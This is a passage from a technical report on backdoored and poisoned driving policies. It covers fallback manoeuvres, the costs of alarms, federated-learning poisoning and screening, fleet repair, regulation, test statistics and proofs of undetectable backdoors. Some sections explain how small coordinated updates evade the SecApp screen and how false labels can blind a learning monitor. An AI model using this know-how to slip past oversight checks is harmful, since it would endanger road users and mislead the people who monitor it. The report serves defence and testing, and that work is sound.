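If even the fallback cannot continue safely, the vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. The simplest is to brake to a stop in the lane. Pulling over to the shoulder gets the vehicle out of traffic, but it requires lane changes and therefore reliable information about the surroundings.

Stopping or pulling over to reduce risk can itself cause injury if the vehicle misjudges what has happened. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. No poisoning was involved, but a poisoned perception network could cause the same kind of misjudgement.

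UN Regulation No. 157 already governs these manoeuvres for systems that drive in a motorway lane while a human driver remains available to take over. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to do so, the system must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts the manoeuvre. It then switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s².

Ten seconds is far too long to leave a poisoned policy in control, since a car at 100 km/h covers 278 m in that time. The regulation allows the manoeuvre to start immediately after a severe failure, but a manufacturer would need to justify treating a strong poisoning alarm as a severe failure. Alternatively, the fallback controller could drive during the ten seconds.

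The braking target is also too gentle for some emergencies. At 4 m/s², the car in the pedestrian example has only 0.4 s before it must start braking. The regulation treats emergency braking for an imminent collision separately and allows the car to brake harder. Engineers should keep emergency braking independent of the policy, so that it still works during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, lets a vehicle leave its stopped state only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. If the suspected cause is a backdoor, that check should cover the driving policy as well as the scene, because the backdoor remains even if the trigger has left. Manufacturers need to check the latest amendments and the rules in each country where they sell.

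### Whether acting on an alarm does more good than harm

Even an accurate alarm can make things worse if it comes too late or triggers the wrong response. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models. The failures were ordinary ones, not caused by attacks.

They saved the simulator's complete state at regular points in each run, then restored it and tried different responses from there. They simulated 128,340 continuations of 1,562 runs. A state counted as recoverable if, by a cautious estimate, the robot had at least a 50% chance of finishing the task in the time left.

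For one of the models, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a state from which the robot could recover by carrying on. With a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses and retracts before trying again, the figure rose to 33. But for a deliberately weakened version of the model, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Engineers therefore need to retest a response that helps one policy before using it with another.

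Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it pays to stop the robot and start again. In simplified form, the highest worthwhile false alarm rate is

*f*\* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *S*/*C*

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *S* is the average saving per failed run from stopping early, and *C* is the extra cost of each false alarm. They measured costs in resets and valued the time of a typical successful run at a tenth of a reset.

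One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had not moved far for some time. With *p* = 13.7%, *S* = 0.079 and *C* = 1.24, it would break even if it raised false alarms in 1.0% of successful runs. It raised them in 7.25%, so acting on its alarms was worse than ignoring them, even though it detected 88% of failures. A detector that flagged every failure immediately would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%.

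None of the monitors clearly reduced costs for either model at full strength, but one reduced them for a weakened model that failed in 34% of runs. Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery instead of a full reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, which supports trying a mild response first.

The study's percentages don't transfer to driving. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so avoiding one prevented little harm. Avoiding a crash prevents far more, but backdoor activations are far rarer than failed robot tasks. In the earlier fleet example, with 3,650 false alarms and one real activation a year, a response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 3,650 times as much harm in the real activation as it causes in each false alarm. If the response works only half the time, the harm it prevents when it works must be more than 7,300 times as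 large. Leaving a larger gap for a few seconds could meet that standard, but an emergency stop on a busy motorway probably couldn't.

### Alarms provoked on purpose

An attacker may want the vehicle to stop. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A monitor that reacts to unfamiliar images could give an attacker another way to stop the vehicle, perhaps with a strange but harmless poster. The attacker would not need a backdoor or access to the training data.

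The effects could spread quickly across a fleet. If 200 of an operator's vehicles passed the poster each hour and each stopped for ten minutes, about 33 would be standing on that stretch of road at any time, possibly blocking an ambulance. A robber could use the same method to stop a particular vehicle in a quiet street.

Graded alarms make it harder for an attacker to force a full stop, especially if stopping requires a predicted collision or an alarm from a second monitor that doesn't use the camera. The vehicle could also use its fallback controller to drive to a safer stopping place.

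The operator shouldn't ignore repeated alarms at the same place, because the poster might be a real trigger. Vehicles could switch to their fallback controllers before reaching it, or take another route. Either response keeps traffic moving whether the poster is a hoax or a trigger, as long as the fallback is sound. An attacker who has also poisoned the fallback could put it in control by provoking an alarm.

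## Screening model updates and repairing the fleet

Stopping one vehicle, or handing it to a fallback controller, does not protect the other vehicles that run the same policy. The operator then has hours or days to find the cause and repair the fleet. It also has to keep new poison out, because policies continue to change while in service.

### How a policy changes after release

Developers can use data from the road to update a policy in two main ways. In central retraining, vehicles upload logs of selected drives, people or software label them, and engineers train a new version on the old and new data together. In federated learning, each participant trains its own copy of the policy and sends only the proposed weight changes to a server, which combines them into a shared version.

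Some robot fleets already learn from data collected during operation. Jadhav and colleagues mention Sirius-Fleet and two related systems, which retrain both the policy and its failure predictors on human interventions, so one corrupted batch could damage both.

Central retraining and federated learning can both end with an over-the-air update, in which vehicles download the new policy. Signing the update doesn't protect against poison already in the policy. With central retraining, engineers can at least inspect the logs. Federated learning keeps the logs on the vehicles, which protects privacy but leaves the server with only numerical model updates to check.

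### How a participant corrupts a shared policy

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, attacked and defended a driving policy that several participants train together. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current policy to every participant.
2. Each participant drives with it in simulation and calculates a gradient, a list of changes to the weights that should raise the reward.
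3. The participants send their gradients to the server.
4. The server combines the gradients and updates the policy.

If the server simply averages the gradients, a single participant can shift the result by any amount. Suppose nine participants send 1 for some weight and the tenth sends −19. The average is −1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

The participants trained in digital twins, simulations that engineers keep matched to a physical system. Zhang and colleagues built theirs from drone recordings of the I-695 motorway in Baltimore and varied the noise, manoeuvres and starting positions. In a line of five cars, the policy controlled the acceleration of the middle three while the lead car braked to a stop. The researchers measured the share of more than 50,000 scenarios that ended without a collision, excluding those in which a collision was unavoidable.

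With ten honest participants, this share was 100%. With two malicious participants and plain averaging, it fell to between 8% and 15%, depending on which of eight attacks they used. In one example, the leading car braked abruptly and the car behind it kept accelerating until they collided.

### How the server screens contributions

The defence, SecApp, screens the gradients in each round before the server combines them:

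1. It forms a majority set. A gradient belongs to the set if more than half of all the gradients, counting itself, lie within a distance ψ of it.
2. It picks the gradient in the set that is closest to the set's average. This is the centre, *c*.
3. It compares every gradient *g* with *m*, the combined gradient from the previous round, and accepts *g* only if ‖*g* − *m*‖ ≤ λ‖*c* − *m*‖.
4. It averages the accepted gradients.

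With ψ = 1 and λ = 10, the policy avoided collisions in 100% of scenarios under all eight attacks. SecApp wrongly rejected 0.4% to 3.8% of honest participants and accepted 0.1% to 2.0% of malicious ones. It still worked when 40% of the participants were malicious, but performance dropped sharply once they made up more than half. Combining the gradients for 2,000 rounds took about 10 seconds.

An operator has to choose both settings carefully, before seeing the attack. With ψ = 0.1, the screen rejected so many honest gradients that the policy avoided collisions in only 82% of scenarios even without an attack. With ψ = 10, three of the eight attacks passed the screen.

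Zhang and colleagues also prove that training converges if fewer than half of the participants are malicious and several other conditions hold. Convergence here means roughly that no small change to the weights would improve the average reward much. Training can converge in this sense and still leave a backdoor in the policy, because a rare trigger hardly affects the average.

The driving task is also simple. The policy receives eight numbers describing gaps, speeds and accelerations. It doesn't steer, and it can brake at up to 12 m/s², which is harder than most road cars can manage.

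### Why small, coordinated updates get through

A screen for outliers has to tolerate normal differences between honest participants, so an attacker can get past it by keeping malicious updates within that tolerance. Suppose each gradient is a single number. Eight honest participants send 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1, and the previous combined value was 0.9. If two malicious participants send 5.0, SecApp rejects both. If both send 1.8, they are within 1 of every honest value and join the majority set. The centre becomes 1.1, which is 0.2 from the previous value, so the third step accepts anything within 10 × 0.2 = 2 of the previous value. Both malicious values pass, and the average rises from 1.0 to 1.16.

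A backdoor changes what the policy does only in scenes that honest participants rarely or never encounter. Their gradients would soon counteract a change that made ordinary driving worse, but they do almost nothing to counteract a backdoor, so small changes can add up over many rounds.

A stricter screen can also reject more honest updates. Gradients from honest participants vary more in reinforcement learning than in most federated learning, because each participant explores a different environment. A car in the only snowy town the fleet serves may send updates that look like outliers, and rejecting them would discard experience that the other cars lack.

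When Zhang and colleagues averaged every gradient in the majority set and skipped the later steps, the share of collision-free scenarios fell below 30% under seven of the eight attacks. Earlier screening rules also failed against attacks that stay close to honest behaviour. The table gives the percentage of collision-free scenarios for four attacks. Of the ten earlier screening rules compared, only FedPG-BR was designed for federated reinforcement learning.

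| What the malicious participants send | Plain averaging | Median of each weight's changes | FedPG-BR | SecApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large random numbers | 14.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Small changes that add up over time | 11.5 | 10.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradients no farther from any honest one than honest ones are from each other | 12.7 | 100 | 13.8 | 100 |
| Gradients whose total distance from the honest ones stays in the honest range | 10.3 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 100 |

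SecApp also withstood what the researchers call the worst case, an adaptive attack by someone who knows the screening rule. But that attack is designed to move the combined gradient as far as possible, not to plant a behaviour unnoticed. SecApp accepted only 0.1% of the attack's malicious participants, the lowest figure for any attack, so this was probably a weak test of whether SecApp can catch well-hidden poisoning.

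The researchers also tested three backdoors. The backdoors' success rates were between 82% and 90% with plain averaging and about 3% with SecApp. Taking the median of each weight's changes also kept the rates below 10%. Under plain averaging, the backdoors cut the share of scenarios without a collision to between 14% and 27%. If the trigger was absent from those scenarios, ordinary release tests would have exposed the backdoors. A backdoor that leaves normal driving intact would be a harder test of the defenses.

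An operator can add checks that don't depend on outliers in a single round. It can verify each vehicle's identity, so that one attacker can't pose as a majority, and sum each vehicle's deviations from the average over many rounds, which would expose a small but consistent push in one direction. It can also store every gradient for later investigation. The network in this study has about 133,000 weights, so storing ten gradients a round for 2,000 rounds would take only about 11 GB, but this would be impractical for a model with billions of weights.

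### From an alarm to a repaired fleet

The procedure below follows from how backdoors behave. Apparently, nobody has published a test of the whole sequence on a vehicle fleet.

| Step | What engineers do | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Save the sensor data, network activations, commands, monitor scores and software versions from around the alarm | A complete, unaltered record with matching timestamps |
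| Replay | Run the record through the suspect policy and an earlier one | The suspect policy reproduces the commands in the record |
| Separate poisoning from ordinary failure | Remove the suspected trigger from the scene and add it to others | The behaviour follows the trigger, not the difficulty of the scene |
| Restrict | Withdraw the version, or bar it from the conditions in which the alarm occurred | A credible risk, without waiting for proof |
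| Roll back | Install an earlier version | The earlier version passes the same tests and predates the suspect data |
| Trace | Find the data, update or supplier that introduced the behaviour | Training without the suspected source removes the behaviour |
| Retrain | Train without that source | A known origin for the remaining data and the starting weights |
| Verify | Test the new version in closed loop, with and without the trigger | The backdoor doesn't activate, and ordinary driving is no worse |

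A replay is useful only if it reproduces what happened. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of robot arms to recalculate the policies' internal activity. They used a task only if the median difference between the replayed and recorded actions was at most 2°. The vehicle should also record any random numbers the policy used and which subnetwork was running.

If only the suspect policy misbehaves in the replay, something in the newer version is responsible, though it could be an ordinary training fault. If both policies misbehave, they may share the poison, or the scene may be difficult. If neither does, engineers should look at the hardware, the timing and the software around the policy. The recorded images don't change when the policy steers differently, so a replay is most reliable for the first moments after the trigger, and engineers need a simulator after that.

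To distinguish poisoning from ordinary failure, engineers can insert the suspected trigger into scenes that the policy normally handles well. Suppose the policy swerves in 90 of 100 such scenes with a certain traffic cone, but in only two with other cones. Poor visibility can't explain that difference, but an accidental correlation in the training data could, so proof of tampering has to come from the data's history. A negative result is also weak evidence if engineers recreated the trigger only roughly, because attackers can train a backdoor to ignore near matches.

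Restriction shouldn't wait for the investigation to finish. At the rate estimated earlier for two cars passing together, a fleet of 10,000 vehicles would encounter the trigger about 650 times a day, or nearly 2,000 times during a three-day analysis.

Rolling back is quick, but the earlier version may carry the same poison. If corrupted recordings entered the dataset in March, the April and June versions may both contain the backdoor, in which case returning from June to April would not remove it. The earlier version should pass the replay and predate the suspect data. Until engineers know when the poison arrived, using the fallback controller or parking the fleet is safer than installing an arbitrary old version. Rolling back also restores faults that later versions fixed. Many update systems block old software to stop attackers from reinstalling versions with known weaknesses, so the manufacturer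 may have to sign the old policy as a new release.

Stored model versions help engineers trace a backdoor faster. If the manufacturer has kept 16 versions and the backdoor persisted once it appeared, engineers can find the first affected version in four tests by testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range. They can then examine what changed just before it. Checking labels alone isn't enough, because the world-model attack by Shuai and colleagues used genuine driving actions throughout.

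Retraining should start from weights saved before the poisoning, because a backdoor can survive further training on clean data, as one partly did in *BadNets*.

### When the monitor keeps learning

Attackers can also target a monitor that learns on the road. The streaming monitor of Jadhav and colleagues learns from a success or failure label for each run, which they assume is correct. An attacker who can falsify labels could train the monitor to treat the activity caused by a backdoor as harmless. A near miss correctly labeled a success could have the same effect, much as it can raise the alarm threshold.

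The monitor's design includes a partial safeguard, an anchor that pulls the refitted last layer towards the weights it had before deployment. In a simplified case with a single weight, which starts at θ₀ and responds only to the suspicious activity, the weight after *n* such runs with the label "success" is

θ = *a*θ₀ / (*n* + *a*)

where *a* is the strength of the anchor. With *a* = 10, ten false labels halve the weight and 90 reduce it to a tenth. With *a* = 100, the attacker needs ten times as many, but the monitor also learns more slowly from honest labels.

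Freezing the monitor would prevent this kind of poisoning, but a frozen monitor can stop working when the policy changes. In the recorded robot runs, the frozen monitor's average AUROC fell from 0.62 on the original task to 0.54, close to chance, after the task and policy version changed. The learning monitor's rose from 0.56 to 0.66. A rollback also changes the policy, so engineers should refit and recalibrate the monitor for the version they install.

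Jadhav and colleagues point out that stopping a run hides its outcome. If a car brakes after an alarm, nobody learns whether it would have crashed, so the most useful alarms may never get a label. An operator could have people review those cases, run a frozen copy of the monitor beside the learning one, and accept each change to the learning monitor only if it still detects a private set of test backdoors.

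### The rules in late 2026

The UN vehicle rules and industry standards deal with poisoned models mostly by implication.

| Rule or standard | Status in late 2026 | Bearing on poisoned models |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 155, cybersecurity management | In force in countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan | Implied: manufacturers must manage cyber threats throughout a vehicle's life |
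| UN Regulation No. 156, software updates | In force in countries that apply it | Implied: it governs how manufacturers document and deliver updates, not what a model has learned |
| UN Regulation No. 185, automated driving systems | Draft, not yet in force | Implied through safety management and monitoring in service |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26, automated driving systems | Adopted in June 2026, but countries still have to put it into national law | Implied in the same way |
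| ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity engineering | Voluntary standard | Implied: its threat analysis can include poisoning |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification | Closest, because it covers training data, but mainly concerned with errors, not attackers |

Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer to monitor for attacks and report the results to its approval authority at least once a year. That reporting schedule is far too slow for a fleet with an active backdoor, so the operator needs its own procedure. Regulation No. 156 helps with a rollback because it requires manufacturers to know which software each vehicle runs. But a poisoned policy could still meet the regulation's requirements if the manufacturer documented and delivered the update properly.

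The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the rules on automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones. The United Nations (2026) sent out the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it can't be in force before the end of January 2027.

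The new rules require manufacturers to monitor performance continuously and vehicles to store safety-relevant data, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. This would help investigators preserve and replay an event, but the rules may not require storing the camera images and network activations they need. The rules also don't cover driver-assistance systems, which can run learned policies too. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises the global version in *ADS* (2026). The summary lists a safety case, testing, and monitoring and reporting after release, but doesn't mention poisoning.

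The EU's AI Act names data poisoning and model poisoning in its cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, but it largely exempts vehicles that fall under EU type-approval law and leaves their AI requirements to future vehicle legislation. The UN rules on automated driving may also change. GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

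## Testing a detector and what the test can prove

A monitor, its alarm threshold and the vehicle's response can each work well separately and still fail together. A useful test therefore runs the whole system against attacks that the system's designers have not seen. Even a perfect result supports only a limited claim, because the number of trials is finite and a real attacker may use an attack the testers didn't try.

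### A test protocol

1. One team builds the monitor and the response, then freezes every setting. A second team trains the test policies, some clean and some poisoned, and hands them over without revealing which are which.
2. The second team keeps some attack families secret during the design stage. If the designers worked with printed patches and corrupted lane lines, for example, the test might add triggers made of nearby traffic.
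3. The policies drive in closed loop, so a late or clumsy response has consequences. In the simulator, each triggered run happens twice from the same starting point, once with the response switched off. This shows whether the backdoor would have caused harm.
4. A third team plays the adaptive attacker. It receives the monitor's code, threshold and calibration data, then trains backdoors that keep the score low. It also looks for harmless objects that set off the alarm.
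5. The monitor runs on the vehicle's own computer with all the usual software active. A smaller set of runs on a closed track, with dummy obstacles, checks the cameras, brakes and steering that the simulator only imitates.

Without the clean policies, a monitor that flagged every newly trained policy would get a perfect score, because it would catch all the poisoned ones. Results for the adaptive attack should state how much computing time and how many attempts the attackers had, since a monitor that stops ten attempts may fail on the eleventh.

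The main measure is the share of backdoor activations that the vehicle counters before the recovery deadline, at a stated false alarm rate. Suppose a backdoor activates in 200 runs that would otherwise end in a crash. The monitor raises an alarm in 180 of them, the alarm comes early enough in 150, and the vehicle avoids the crash in 140. The detection rate is 90%, but the vehicle avoided only 70% of the crashes. The results should also include any new collisions that the response causes.

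The share of attacks a detector stops and its false alarm rate have to be measured at the same threshold. Xiong and colleagues measured their simulator results and their lowest false alarm rates at different thresholds, so the two can't be combined.

Engineers can measure false alarms on public roads by running the monitor in shadow mode, where it records alarms but the vehicle doesn't act on them. They have to keep tests of poisoned policies in the simulator or on the track.

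### How many hours and trials

If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). At a rate of one per 1,000 hours, the chance of having none in 3,000 hours is about 5%. A test with no false alarms in 3,000 independent hours therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a rate below one per 1,000 hours.

A similar calculation works for misses. A miss is an activation event that the vehicle fails to stop in time. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%, so 300 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 1%.

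A single failure makes the test considerably longer.

| Failures during the test | Hours needed to support fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours | Trials needed to support a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,996 | 299 |
| 1 | 4,744 | 473 |
| 2 | 6,296 | 628 |
| 3 | 7,754 | 773 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they keep driving after each false alarm until the numbers look good enough, the 95% no longer holds.

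The shortest test also rejects many good monitors. A monitor that averages one false alarm per 3,000 hours, three times better than required, has only a 37% chance of completing a 3,000-hour test without one. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to average about one per 58,000 hours. A longer test that allows a few false alarms rejects fewer good monitors and supports the claim with the same confidence.

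Testing before release can't establish very low false alarm rates. The target in the earlier fleet example was one false alarm per 3.65 million hours. Supporting it would take about 11 million hours without a false alarm, or three years of driving for that fleet. The monitor and the policy would probably change several times in that time, and each change weakens the case for counting the earlier hours.

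### When the trials are not independent

Three thousand hours of testing on one sunny route are not independent, because the scenes are much the same every day. A large fleet could collect that many hours in one morning without any driving in snow. The test should cover the seasons, roads and times of day in which the vehicle will operate, and the results should include a separate rate for difficult conditions.

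Repeated runs of the same poisoned policy may not be independent tests of the monitor. Suppose testers train 30 poisoned policies and run each ten times. If the monitor either always catches a given policy or always misses it, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent results. With no misses, they support a miss rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, rather than the 1% that 300 independent results would support.

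Results from runs of the same policy are usually partly correlated. With *m* runs per policy and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of trials is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For ten runs per policy and ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55 independent trials, which supports a miss rate below roughly 5%. Testers therefore get more from their budget by training more policies and running each one fewer times, even though training costs more than driving.

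The claim also covers only attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If a monitor reliably stops attacks from seven withheld families, randomly sampled from all possible families, it could still fail against up to 35% of families at 95% confidence. An attacker will look for a family that the monitor fails to stop rather than choose one at random.

### How researchers have tested backdoor defences

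Published tests rarely come close to this protocol. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K (more than a million larger photographs).

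About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most did not discuss what the defence does to a clean model. The five most common attacks in these papers were old, with the newest dating from 2021. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) similarly complain in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all researchers test their defences only on backdoored models and don't report false positives on clean ones.

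Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three sets of images. The successful runs took over 170 days of computing time. On ImageNet-1K, only the Metasift defence kept attack success at about 1% or less while the model still classified roughly 66% to 80% of clean images correctly. The others left the backdoor working, ruined the model or failed to finish.

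Metasift performed poorly on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. It reduced average accuracy on clean images to 12.6%, even when nobody had poisoned the data. A manufacturer that read only the ImageNet results would not have known about this problem.

BadExpert and Scale-Up are closer to a vehicle monitor because they work while the model is in use. On CIFAR-100, average attack success ranged from 67% to 99% with BadExpert and from 49% to 84% with Scale-Up, depending on how much of the data was poisoned. When the researchers repeated one test ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run could have made a defence look much better or worse than it was.

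The researchers used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understates how well several of the defences can work. They also tested only image classifiers. Their figures therefore can't be used to predict how a driving monitor will perform, but they are good evidence that success on one dataset and one kind of trigger may not carry over to other datasets and triggers.

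### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Better testing cannot remove every limit on detection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) construct backdoors that no efficient program can find, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. An efficient program is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger.

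One type of backdoor can be added to any classifier through a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. Someone who can only submit inputs and observe outputs has no practical chance of finding an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. An engineer who reads the weights might still discover the signature check.

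Another construction withstands even a full inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which a network's first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Each unit in this layer calculates a weighted sum *u* of the inputs and outputs cos(2π*u*). The attacker chooses the weights so that one secret change to the input moves every *u* by almost exactly a whole number plus a half. If *u* goes from 0.20 to 3.70, for example, the output goes from 0.31 to −0.31. Because every unit's output changes sign, the final score does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

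To anyone without the secret, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Distinguishing them from random numbers would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A monitor that counts neurons outside their normal range would probably miss the activation too, because 0.31 and −0.31 are both ordinary outputs.

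The attacker needs to control only the random numbers, so a customer could specify the data and training program, verify that the supplier used both, and still receive a backdoored network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers or have several parties generate them together. This works if the supplier only provides computing power, but not if the manufacturer also relies on the supplier to design the training.

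The proof covers networks with a single hidden layer, and the researchers give a similar construction for another simple type. Driving policies have many layers, and developers normally train all of them. The researchers also expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would usually not meet this strong standard of undetectability, because existing statistical methods can expose them. Most of the attacks in the threat table rely on poisoned data, so inspection may still find some of them.

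### Newer constructions

Later work extends these results to more networks, but each extension has a gap between what it proves and what manufacturers use.

| Work | Networks covered | Claim | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer with random weights | Proof, under cryptographic assumptions | Much simpler than a driving policy |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network that its developer scrambles before release | Proof, under stronger assumptions | No practical way to do the scrambling |
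| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Proof, compared with a noisy copy of the clean network | Suppliers don't normally release noisy copies |
| Eggen and colleagues | Two common types of image classifier | Conjecture and experiments | No proof |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Proof that holds whatever the inspector's computing power | Restrictions on every layer |

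In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues assume that developers protect trade secrets by scrambling their networks with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

The 2026 paper closest to driving is *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, by Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues. They add a faint pattern to the last layers of an image classifier and hide it under random noise. On a set of traffic signs, the trigger worked in 61% to 75% of cases, depending on the network. They also tested three existing detectors on backdoored and clean networks, using three sets of images. The average difference between the shares of backdoored and clean networks flagged was 0.12, where 1 is perfect detection and 0 is guessing.

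On the traffic signs, one network's accuracy without the trigger fell from 94.4% to 87.4%, which a release test might detect. Another's fell only from 98.0% to 97.6%. Further training on clean data did not reliably repair the networks. It reduced attack success from 60.8% to 21.9% for one traffic-sign network, but the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time on two networks trained on everyday photographs.

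Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this proof compares the backdoored network with a noisy copy of the clean one, not with the clean network itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the noisy copy gives almost the same answers as the original, so a detector that flagged it would be raising a false alarm. The objection still has some force, because a manufacturer might be happy to reject any network with unexplained noise in its weights, provided it could recognise the noise.

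Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. None of five standard defences removed the backdoor without making the network unusable. They conjecture that no practical test can distinguish such a network from a clean one.

The strongest guarantee of undetectability comes from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). In its construction, an attacker who holds a secret can change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same. A comparable failure in a driving policy would be treating a blocked road like a clear one. Clean networks of this type also have pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The main difference in a backdoored network is that the attacker knows one of these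 pairs, so an inspector has almost nothing to detect.

The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that never stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness that they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with finding in the 2022 construction for random Fourier features. Someone without the secret can efficiently find tampered inputs that are more effective than the attacker's.

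The 2022 construction is easy to build. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built it with two standard Python libraries. After they adjusted one setting, the secret change reversed the classifier's answer at least 99.8% of the time, while a random change did so about half the time. The researchers ran six statistical tests and found no significant difference between the backdoored network and a clean one. However, the inputs contained at most 128 numbers, and the cryptographic proofs don't establish that detection is hard at that size. The researchers also didn't test an inspector who chooses each query based on the previous answer.

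Using the backdoor may leave traces that the guarantee doesn't cover. Collins and colleagues point out that the attacker adds the same change to the input every time, so a pattern could appear in stored logs. A fleet that records sensor data around suspicious events might find it.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise, and averages the outputs. If the trigger changes the input only slightly, the noisy copies are nearly the same with or without it, so the averages must be close.

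Suppose a model reads one number and outputs a value between −1 and 1, and the defender averages its output over all inputs within a distance σ. If a trigger moves the input by δ, the ranges averaged with and without it differ by at most a piece of length δ at each end, so the averages differ by at most δ/σ. With δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the trigger can change the averaged output by no more than 0.1, however the attacker built the model. With δ = 3 and the same σ, the bound is 3, which guarantees nothing because the output can never change by more than 2.

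The defender therefore needs to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger, and increasing σ makes the model less accurate. A sticker greatly changes the pixels it covers, and a trigger made of passing cars changes much of the image, so averaging is poorly suited to many of the attacks in the threat table.

Driving adds two difficulties. Running ten noisy copies one after another would take a 99 ms policy almost a second. Averaging can also be dangerous, because if half of the copies produce a path to the left of an obstacle and half a path to the right, the average path goes straight into it. A vehicle could choose the most common manoeuvre instead, but the calculation above would then no longer guarantee a small change.

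### Why no detector works against every attack

Pichler and colleagues prove a limit on detection that holds regardless of computing power. In their test, a coin toss decides whether a model's training data is clean or partly backdoored, and the detector has to say which. If the number of possible data samples is infinite, every detector has some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing, which is wrong half the time. This remains true even if the detector knows the exact distribution of clean data and receives the training set as well as the model.

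For example, suppose clean training images come at random from a million possibilities, while the attacker secretly draws from only 1,000 of them. Each of the attacker's images is legitimate, so only repeats could reveal the attack, and they become likely after about 40 images. There are so many possible real photographs that repeats would practically never occur.

The theorem gives a minimum size for the training set when the number of possible samples is finite. For an error rate of 10% and attacks whose data overlaps with clean data by at most 0.1%, a set of traffic-sign images would need at least 10³⁶⁹⁹⁰⁴ examples. For a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about ten. The researchers extend the result to detectors that judge a single input, which is closer to what a monitor on the road does.

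These numbers are less discouraging than they look, because the theorem counts any sufficiently different source of data as a backdoor, whether or not it leads to dangerous behaviour. In the invented example, the attacker's images are all genuine, and a policy trained on them might drive well. The theorem also requires one detector to handle every possible attack. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific situations and conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attacker or the data. A threat specification supplies those assumptions, and the test should try to violate them.

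*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation (2024)* studies a game that is even closer to real-time monitoring. The attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen trigger and almost nowhere else, and the defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. If computing time is unlimited, the defender's success depends essentially on how flexible the set of possible functions is. With limited time, defence is possible for any set of functions that a program can learn efficiently, but under certain cryptographic assumptions it is impossible for the set of all reasonably small computer circuits. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no monitor can be relied on to recognise every trigger in every network. The result doesn't settle whether policies produced by ordinary training are that hard to defend.

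### Hidden in the weights, visible on the road

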